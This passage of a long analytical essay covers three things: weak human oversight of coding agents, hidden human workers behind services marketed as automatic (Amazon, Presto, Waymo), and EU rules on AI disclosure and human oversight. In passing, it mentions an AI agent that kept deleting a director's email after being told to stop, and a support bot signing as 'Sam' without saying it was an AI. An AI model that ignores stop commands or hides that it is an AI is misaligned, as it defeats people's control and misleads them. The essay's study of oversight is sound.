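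There is much less evidence that using coding agents makes people worse at finding errors in code. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of skill loss in several fields and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but the essay study didn't test whether people had become worse at finding errors in code. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues before their experiment reported coding skills that were "getting rusty", which is believable but is one person's impression.

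The experiment gives mixed evidence on whether using agents weakens oversight. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects and beginners 17 per cent, so if agents do erode programming skill, oversight will probably suffer. These groups had only seven and six people, however. A strong version of the argument also predicts that participants with more experience of AI agents would do worse than the others, but they did not. Such a small study could have missed a moderate effect, and it recorded people's experience only once rather than following them over time.

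The feedback loop is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which people preferred chatbots that flattered them, which makes it plausible that approval doesn't always reflect good judgement. But they don't present a case in which tired developers' approvals made a coding agent worse.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorize, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The difference between the tools is real, but the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* adapted within one session once somebody showed them what they had missed. Objectors could fairly cite this as evidence, though only for people who get such feedback.

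Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the argument that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. But they reply that explanations demand attention that people are already short of, and that no interface can fix an overlong shift or a reviewer who doesn't know the subject. This is their best-supported reply, since experienced users in the Magentic-UI study had a full trace and a linked checklist and still missed about half of the wrong answers.

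The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems more reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated this, and that safety rules require oversight now. They also doubt that training on people's preferences would make systems reliable enough, for the same reason that they worry about the feedback loop. The results for auto mode partly support the objection, since a program was much better than the testers at stopping clearly dangerous commands. That support is limited, because recognizing that a command deletes a database is easier than knowing whether the club's refunds should count from the day of the charge.

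Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers of agents group related changes into one review, let software check whatever needs no human judgement, and ask people to record their own view before they see the agent's. They ask employers to provide breaks and rotations, have people regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding reviewers for speed. They also want the reviewer to be someone who doesn't benefit from approval.

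Several of these proposals fit what Anthropic and OpenAI have done, since an automatic check on routine commands leaves fewer decisions for people. But a developer who has to decide only after auto mode has blocked three actions in a row gets a hard case with little warning. The proposal that people practice without the agent is meant to prepare them for such cases, though the support for it comes mainly from research on other kinds of automation. The evidence for making people think before they approve is mixed, as the experiments with cognitive forcing showed.

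The most promising remedy may be the planted error, which Mitchell and colleagues call a canary. An employer occasionally inserts a known mistake into an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches it. Anthropic's experiment used the same method to measure attention. Telling reviewers what they had missed would resemble the feedback that preceded an improvement in *Looks Fine to Me*, though practice may explain some of that improvement. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed canary with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that canaries are a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the records to judge people's performance.

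## Human workers behind services presented as automatic

Customers of some services believe that software is doing a job when a person they can't see is doing some or all of it. They may then be wrong about what the software can do and about who is watching them.

Star and Strauss (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, argued that no work is inherently visible or invisible. People recognize work by indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object, and the indicators change with the setting. Star and Strauss also examined how a domestic worker becomes a "non-person". The podcast Talking About Organizations summarizes their cases as ones where people see the product but not the worker, the worker but not the product, or neither. The services below mostly belong to the first group, since the customer gets a receipt, a meal or a ride and sees nobody.

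In their 2019 book *Ghost Work*, Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri gave that name to the paid human labour behind apps and AI systems that users take to be automatic. Companies often say such a system has a "human in the loop". The phrase covers at least three jobs: advising the software, taking control from it, and checking its results afterwards.

### Amazon's shops without checkouts

In a shop with Amazon's Just Walk Out technology, customers take what they want and leave. Cameras and sensors track who took what, and the customer gets a receipt later.

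In April 2024, Amazon said it was removing the system from its US grocery shops, and a claim went viral that more than 1,000 people in India had been watching videos to make the checkouts accurate. The claim came from an article that the technology news site The Information had published almost a year earlier. The site reported that in mid-2022 Amazon had over 1,000 workers in India who labelled images and video to train the system and also checked some transactions. Amazon disputed the number but acknowledged both kinds of work.

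After the claim spread, Amazon (2024) said that its software generates receipts automatically, and that its staff label data but don't watch live video of shoppers to produce them. In Axios' *Amazon pushes back on perception of Just Walk Out* (2024), Jon Jenkins, the vice president responsible, said that some staff in India watch videos "after the fact" to train the system. He added that a team of "way less than 1,000" people also helps to make sure receipts are accurate in a small percentage of cases.

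Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, told Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*, that people review a small sample of videos before the customer gets a receipt, including sessions in which the software's confidence was low. He declined to give the percentage. Asked about a report that people had been involved in 700 of every 1,000 sessions in 2022, Kumar said 700 "sounds high", but agreed that staff had labelled a significant portion of the early sessions in large shops. He said they did this for training, not while the system was producing the receipt.

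These accounts are compatible, but they are relevant to different questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff check 50 of 1,000 sessions before the receipts go out and label another 650 later for training. The 50 are relevant to how well the software works, while all 700 matter to a shopper who dislikes strangers watching the video. Amazon's denial that people watch live mainly addresses how well the software works, since a recording shows as much of the shopper as live video does.

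Amazon has since decided to close its own Go and Fresh shops, but it reports that Just Walk Out operates in over 360 locations run by other companies.

### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation sold a system called Presto Voice that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The US securities regulator described how it worked in a settled case, the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025). Presto first used another company's technology, then introduced its own in September 2022. Presto's version worked like this:

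1. Software turned the customer's speech into text.
2. The text appeared in front of a worker off-site, often in the Philippines or India.
3. The worker entered the order into the restaurant's system.
4. Software turned the confirmation into speech and played it to the customer.

A worker was involved in every order. In a more advanced version that Presto began piloting in June 2023, workers still entered about 70 per cent of orders.

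Between October 2022 and May 2023, however, Presto claimed to investors in five registration statements that its product eliminated human order taking. It also reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95 per cent, but it counted only interventions by restaurant staff. Presto classed an order as having no intervention even if someone in the Philippines typed in the whole order, as long as nobody at the restaurant had to help. In January 2023 one executive objected internally that the company was not disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

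Presto corrected its statements after it learned that the SEC was investigating. In December 2023 it disclosed that, even when only help from restaurant staff counted as human intervention, the rate of orders taken without intervention averaged 85 per cent across the restaurants using its own technology. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to stop violating securities law and, after considering its financial condition, imposed no fine.

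A rate that counts only restaurant staff can still be useful to restaurants. According to Entrepreneur, Presto told restaurants that the system would free their workers to prepare food, and a manager who wants that has little reason to care who types in the order. An investor does care, because a company that needs a worker for every order has costs that grow with its sales. Presto could have published one rate counting only restaurant staff and another counting all workers, with each properly labelled.

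The 70 per cent figure for human help doesn't necessarily mean a high rate of machine error. In Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*, a later chief executive argued that workers were stepping in too often, and so "artificially repressing the efficiency of the AI". He had an obvious interest in thinking so, but if a worker steps in early, nobody finds out whether the software would have got the order right.

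### Remote staff for driverless cars

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies with self-driving vehicles about the people who help the vehicles remotely. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Aurora's remote staff can only give its driverless trucks information or advice. A truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to follow it.

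Waymo's letter describes a similar arrangement for its robotaxis. The car's software sends a request to a human agent when a situation is ambiguous, even if it could confidently proceed alone. The agent might check whether the cabin is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle, and the software can reject the advice. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the software resolves most requests before anyone answers. About half the agents work in the Philippines, and a specialist team in the US handles collisions and other complex events.

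Waymo denies that its staff drive the cars. It has a tool that lets a US agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but it told Markey that it had used this tool only in training. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) also reports this statement.

A remote worker's advice can still determine what a self-driving car does. The NTSB investigated a Waymo car that had stopped near a school bus in Austin. The car's software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car then passed the bus while its stop arms were still extended. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The software controlled the car throughout, but it relied on the agent for the key fact. A system may be able to reject a path that would cause a collision but have no good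 way to reject a wrong answer from a person.

Remote staff also respond to accidents. After a Waymo car struck a student, who reported minor injuries, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

Tesla's remote staff normally give advice or issue limited commands, but as a last resort they can drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less.

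The jobs in these services differ in ways that "human in the loop" doesn't convey:

| What the person does | Example | What an outsider needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Advises the software | Waymo agent answers a question | How often the software uses the advice, and how often the advice is wrong |
| Takes control | Tesla operator moves a stuck car | How often, at what speed, and after what delay |
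| Checks the result | Amazon reviewer looks at a shopping session | What share people check, and what share they correct |
| Does a step as routine | Presto worker enters the order | What share of jobs the software can finish alone |

Presto's original system needs its own row because the worker wasn't backing up the software. The software could not complete an order without one.

### How often do the cars need help?

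Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven autonomous vehicle companies how often remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to tell him. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, argues that the public needs this figure to judge how autonomous the vehicles are. Markey is a critic of the industry, and the report calls remote assistance largely unknown to the public, although Waymo and Zoox had published explanations of it in 2024. Waymo's use of overseas staff, however, came out at a Senate hearing in February 2026, according to Markey's office, which also announced a planned bill with reporting requirements.

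Waymo disclosed that about 70 agents are on duty at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that provides 400,000 paid trips a week. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* treats the number of agents as an important clue to how often the cars need help. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply about 42 million seconds of work a week, or an average of 106 seconds per trip, which is too little for someone to watch every ride continuously.

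The rate could fall almost anywhere below that limit. If agents are busy half the time and spend ten seconds on each request, they handle about five requests per trip. If they are busy a tenth of the time and spend thirty seconds on each request, they handle about one request every three trips.

Waymo called the true figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests is not material to understanding how well its system performs. May Mobility, another of the seven, objected that companies don't measure assistance in a standard way, so their numbers could mislead. For example, if a fleet sends 100 requests, the software resolves 80 before anyone replies, agents answer the other 20, and the cars follow 15 of those answers, the number of "interventions" could be 100, 20 or 15. A regulator could address this by defining each count and asking for all three.

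A bigger worry is that companies could most easily improve a published request rate by having their cars send fewer requests, even when human input would be useful. Regulators would therefore need to consider the rate alongside crashes and traffic violations.

### Ways to disclose the person

Some home robots, such as 1X's NEO, have a mode that lets a remote operator control them. An owner may accept a camera in the kitchen more readily than a stranger who can look through it and move the robot's arms. Owners need to know about the operator before the work starts, so a figure on remote operation in an annual report would come too late.

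A hypothetical home robot that can't load an unfamiliar dishwasher could display this message in its app: "An operator can finish this job. They will see the kitchen and control the arms for about ten minutes." The owner could accept, refuse or choose a later time. While the operator was connected, a light on the robot would stay on, and the software would blur faces and block the view into rooms the owner had excluded. Afterwards, the app would list when the operator connected and what they did.

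Requests for consent work if they are rare, but an owner who gets ten a day may start approving them by reflex, as many users of coding agents do. The owner's consent also doesn't cover a visitor, who may never have seen the app. A robotaxi can't wait for a passenger's permission in the middle of a junction, so the company would have to explain remote assistance when the passenger signs up or books.

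The light can inform visitors only if they know what it means. It could mean that the camera is on, that a person is watching, or that a person is moving the arms. Pilots misread mode displays despite years of training, and drivers can confuse their cars' modes too, so a coloured light with no words is unlikely to work well. A spoken announcement when the operator connects, such as "A person is now controlling this robot", would be clearer, but it might be annoying if operators connect often.

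Limiting what remote operators can see and hear protects people even if they don't notice that a human is involved. Zoox told Markey that its remote staff have no access to riders' personal information. That promise is useful but may be narrower than it sounds, because Zoox says in the same letter that the staff can see and hear what the vehicle's cameras and microphones pick up. Most people consider their conversations personal information, just like their names and phone numbers. A company should therefore specify which cameras and microphones its staff can use, and when.

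No published experiment seems to have tested whether customers notice or understand signs that a remote worker has connected to a service they thought was automatic. It is also unclear whether publishing how often workers intervene would change what customers believe about the software.

### Is it worth telling people?

Privacy is the strongest reason to tell customers about human operators, because customers can act on the information. Someone who knows that an operator is about to connect can close a door or put away a bank statement, which matters even if the operator never makes a mistake.

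The argument about the system's true ability applies mainly to people who make decisions based on that ability. Investors in Presto needed to know about its workers, and a city deciding whether to allow more robotaxis needs the same kind of information. It can also matter to business customers. A restaurant chain that relies on a supplier's remote workers should know what happens if the supplier can no longer pay them.

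Telling every shopper about every human check would be tedious, but that doesn't justify telling people that no human is involved. Many ordinary customers could reasonably say they don't need to know about the checks. A shopper with a correct receipt has lost nothing because a person checked it, much as a phone user loses nothing by not seeing the switch between cells. A short, accurate explanation that customers can find if they want it takes none of their attention otherwise. European duties to disclose AI mostly deal with the reverse case, where people might take a machine for a person.

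Crediting the workers is, on its own, a weaker reason to disclose their role. A sentence on a website won't raise their pay, but it makes it harder for a company to present their skill as the software's. It also gives reporters and regulators a reason to ask about the workers' conditions.

Disclosure could also harm workers by exposing them to more monitoring or to public anger when something goes wrong. But companies already monitor the workers they hide from customers. Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a car, measures agents on correctness and speed, and takes them off live work for retraining as soon as they make a mistake. Aurora links each recorded session to the worker who handled it, though it promises not to retaliate against staff who report fatigue or safety problems.

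The more serious risk is that people will blame the worker. In his report, Markey responded to the school bus incident by asking whether the agent held a US driving licence. A company can reduce this risk by disclosing what the job is, where people do it, how long the shifts are and how managers judge performance, without identifying individual workers. Those details would also help an investigator understand a mistake, since an agent whose managers measure speed has a reason to answer quickly. An investigator who knows only that the agent typed "No" can't tell whether the mistake came from carelessness, a poor video picture or pressure to move on to the next car.

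## European law: when people must be told and when a person must decide

The companies with hidden remote staff could mostly choose how much to disclose about them. European law leaves companies less choice about disclosing AI, and it also gives people a right to human involvement in some decisions. Such rules require lawmakers to define what counts as an automated decision or machine-generated text, and courts to apply those definitions to work that people and software share.

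### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is one of the law's examples.

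A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

Under 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities, a bank can't avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having someone click "confirm" on every refusal. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023 in a case involving Uber, which had deactivated some drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that it hadn't shown their part to be much more than symbolic.

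The EU Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay. A lender turned down an applicant, named in the judgment only as OQ, after getting information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. SCHUFA explained in outline how it calculated scores but withheld the details as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

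In December 2023 the Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan almost every time the score was low. The judges also worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the lender would generally be unable to.

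Formally, SCHUFA's software made a calculation and a person at the bank then decided. But because the calculation determined the outcome, the Court treated it as the decision, even though it came before anyone at the bank had opened the file.

It did not give a percentage for "strongly", and a percentage would be as hard to interpret as the approval rates for coding agents' commands. Knowing what the bank's staff could see would be more useful. Nadia, the loan officer, had the authority and competence to overrule Loandao, but no way to learn that its loan limit was out of date. Her approval of Ahmed's rejection would have been a real human decision by most tests, but it would have added almost nothing to Loandao's decision.

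New York City tried to define the human share of a decision more exactly. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have certain hiring software audited for bias and to notify candidates about it. The rules cover software whose score an employer uses alone, weights more than any other criterion, or uses to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgement. This is clearer than "draws strongly", but the employer is the one who knows how much weight the score gets. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The others may have broken the law, or may have decided that their software had too little influence to be covered, and an outsider can't tell which.

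### What applies in December 2026

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, entered into force in August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. Most of its duties apply to providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use them at work. People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have a deployer's duties.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, changed the AI Act's timetable in July 2026. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the new dates for high-risk systems, the category with the heaviest duties. The National Law Review lists employment, education and credit assessment among the uses affected.

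| Duty | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on solely automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | Whoever makes the decision | In force since May 2018 |
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI (AI Act, Article 50(1)) | Provider | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Put machine-readable marks on generated content (Article 50(2)) | Provider | In force since 2 August for new systems and 2 December for older ones |
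| Tell people about emotion recognition or biometric categorization (Article 50(3)) | Deployer | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Label deepfakes and some published text (Article 50(4)) | Deployer | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems in listed uses, such as credit assessment (Article 14) | Mainly provider | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (Article 14) | Mainly provider | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

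The duties to tell people about AI now apply, but the duty to make it possible for a person to oversee a lending program will not apply for another year. A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### Telling people they are dealing with an AI

Under Article 50(1), providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), approved on 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets this requirement. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

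Article 50(1) is hardest to apply when a person and an AI share the replies. The test is whether a person "properly reviewed" and sent the reply, so the duty to give notice again depends on how well the person reviewed it. Suppose an AI drafts every answer at a help desk. If an employee reads, corrects and sends each draft, the customer is dealing with the employee, so Article 50(1) doesn't require a notice. If each draft goes out automatically unless an employee stops it within five seconds, the provider must give notice, because the Commission doesn't accept the mere possibility of human intervention as a way around the duty. If instead the employee writes some replies and the AI sends others, the provider must disclose which ones came from the AI.

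The Commission doesn't accept a line in the terms and conditions, the word "assistant", a general statement that a website uses AI, or a sound without words as sufficient notice. Cursor's AI support agent, which signed itself "Sam", would clearly fail this standard. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where people are more likely to be misled or become attached, as with financial advice or AI companions. It also warns that people stop noticing banners they see too often.

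The Commission reads the law as placing an extra duty on agents. An agent that books a table or negotiates a price must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. It should also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorization or reports back. But the Commission considers it obvious that coding assistants available only to professional developers are AI, so these don't need a notice.

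Article 50 does not require disclosure when a person does work that customers believe is automated. But the Commission points out that EU consumer law already forbids misleading people about a service's main characteristics. That rule might apply to a company that advertised human work as AI.

### Marks that only software can read

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text so that software can identify the content as generated. A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, gives the details. According to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the Commission judged the code adequate on 8 July, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day. About 190 organizations had signed by the end of July, and CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic,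 Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them. Signing doesn't prove compliance, but a company that hasn't signed has to show that its own methods are good enough.

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) generally calls for marking content with both digitally signed metadata, which is information attached to the file, and a watermark hidden in the content itself. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and very short text needs neither.

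Watermarking is easier to detect in longer texts, as a simplified calculation shows. In one common method, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the model favours one half. Suppose 65 per cent of the model's words come from the favoured half, compared with 50 per cent of a person's. In a text of 200 words, the model would use about 130 favoured words. A person would use about 100, with a standard deviation of 7, and would almost never reach 130 by chance. In a text of 20 words, the model would use about 13 favoured words, and a person would reach 13 or more about 13 per cent of the time.

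Editing also weakens the watermark, much as it faded HaLLMark's orange, but here no display shows which of the original words are left. If a person rewrites half of the 200 words, the count falls to about 115, which roughly one in fifty human texts would also reach.

Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic had explained how it would mark Claude's text, and that experts rejected claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

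Source code is exempt from marking, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. That leaves projects such as the Linux kernel to set their own rules.

### Labels that readers can see

Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. For evidently artistic or satirical work, deployers can place the label where it doesn't spoil the work, such as in the credits.

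They must also label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission gives the example of a newspaper website that publishes an AI summary of an article about a town council decision. A summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it doesn't count as published.

The EU offers free icons that combine "AI" with the word "generated" or "modified". In user tests, icons with a word worked better than icons without one. Deployers may label only the part of a text that came from an AI. Bontcheva and colleagues also encourage them to state what the AI changed, though this is optional. Neither word would quite fit our library committee member's text, because "generated" leaves out her prompt and her edits, and "modified" suggests that the AI altered her writing.

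### An editor with two minutes

Text that has had human review or editorial control doesn't need a label if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

Suppose a local news site has an AI write a 600-word article about a council's plan to close a swimming pool. The AI writes that closure would save 400,000 euros a year, but its source, the council's report, gives that figure for five years, or 80,000 a year. An editor spends two minutes on the article, removes a comma, improves the headline and publishes it.

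The site meets the second condition because its contact page names the owner, who accepts legal responsibility. On the Commission's reading, it doesn't meet the first, so the article needs a label. Review means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of the text and checks its facts. The Commission excludes spelling checks and "cursory editorial approval". Two minutes is enough to read 600 words once, but hardly enough to check them against the council's report as well.

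If the editor had spent fifteen minutes comparing the article with the report, the site could have left off the label, and the editor would probably have caught the mistake. But if the site then had the AI rewrite the reviewed article for its phone app, that version would need a label unless someone reviewed it again, because the Commission considers the exemption void once AI makes a substantive change after the review.

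The answer is less clear if an editor spends the two minutes checking only the savings figure, the most important claim, because the Commission doesn't specify how many facts an editor has to check. The site's lawyer could also point out that the Act itself requires only "a process of human review or editorial control". Nobody will know whether a judge agrees with the Commission's stricter reading until a case comes up.

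In practice, it is hard to prove that a person reviewed an article. The code lets media companies rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories need a written policy, a named person or company responsible, and an overview of their staff and methods, but they don't have to document individual reviews. An inspector could therefore find a good policy but no record of whether anyone reviewed the swimming pool article. The watermark might show that an AI wrote it, if enough of the wording survived, but not how long the editor spent on it or whether the editor opened the report. Publishers also have a reason to claim the exemption broadly, since people who disclose AI use tend to be trusted less.

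The exemption still has merit. The colours and percentages in writing tools show which words came from an AI but not whether anyone has checked them. Article 50(4) comes close to requiring a label for unchecked AI text, because on informative text the label should appear only when an AI was involved and nobody took responsibility for a proper review. That is much more useful to a reader than a label on every article involving AI, which might soon be most articles. However, an article with no label could be human work, AI work that someone checked, or AI work that someone only skimmed.

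### What Article 14 asks of an interface

Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, including programs like Loandao that assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must design them, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As appropriate and proportionate, the person assigned to oversight must be able to:

1. understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for signs of trouble;
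2. remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as the tendency to rely automatically or too much on the output;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

A separate article requires deployers to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

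The first ability is close to what Seamful XAI tries to provide. If the provider knows that Loandao's limit is outdated but the interface doesn't disclose this, that limitation of the system is very hard to understand. The reflection card would be one way to comply, though the article doesn't rule out a general warning that the software can make mistakes.

The fifth ability requires more than a button. The Meta director whose agent was deleting her email told it to stop, but her messages had no effect. The requirement to stop "in a safe state" is also demanding, because an agent that halts halfway through moving customer records may leave a bigger mess than one that finishes.

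The article requires that the overseer be able to stay aware of automation bias, but it doesn't require evidence that the interface reduces it. Being aware of the bias doesn't guarantee that the overseer will resist it, yet a provider could put "Don't rely on this recommendation too much" above every result and argue that it had complied.

The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Even for these systems, the Act does not set a standard for how many false matches the reviewers should catch.

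### Does requiring an overseer help?

Ben Green made the best-known version of this criticism before the AI Act existed. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies can then do harm by making faulty software look safe and letting agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the staff who use it. Green proposed first requiring an agency to justify using the software at all and to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and then letting the public review the agency's case.

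Article 14 of the Act requires systems that people can oversee "effectively", but it sets no test or minimum for this. Defenders of the Act can fairly argue that the word would still make it hard for a provider to claim compliance if its overseers missed most errors in testing. The lack of a set test matters because the Magentic-UI studies showed how much even experienced users can miss. Technical standards could add one. Otherwise, providers will probably document the interface's features, which is much easier than measuring what people do with it.

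Another reply is that oversight is only one safeguard. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and meet accuracy standards. This weakens the criticism but does not remove it, because a bank may tolerate a less accurate program if it believes its loan officers will catch the errors.

I think the strongest reply is that someone who contests a refusal under the GDPR can give a person information the software never collected, and that person can be held accountable for the result. Ahmed, for example, could mention the 2021 regulation himself. This argument doesn't depend on the reviewer catching errors. It supports a right to reach a person who has time to listen, but gives much less support to having an employee approve thousands of routine, uncontested decisions.

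Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to agents, which are meant to work largely without people. They also note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. An ordinary coding agent would probably fall outside Article 14 even after December 2027. If only professional developers can use it, it needs no notice under Article 50(1), and the code it writes needs no mark under Article 50(2). These articles therefore give almost no help to a developer who approves dozens of its commands a day.
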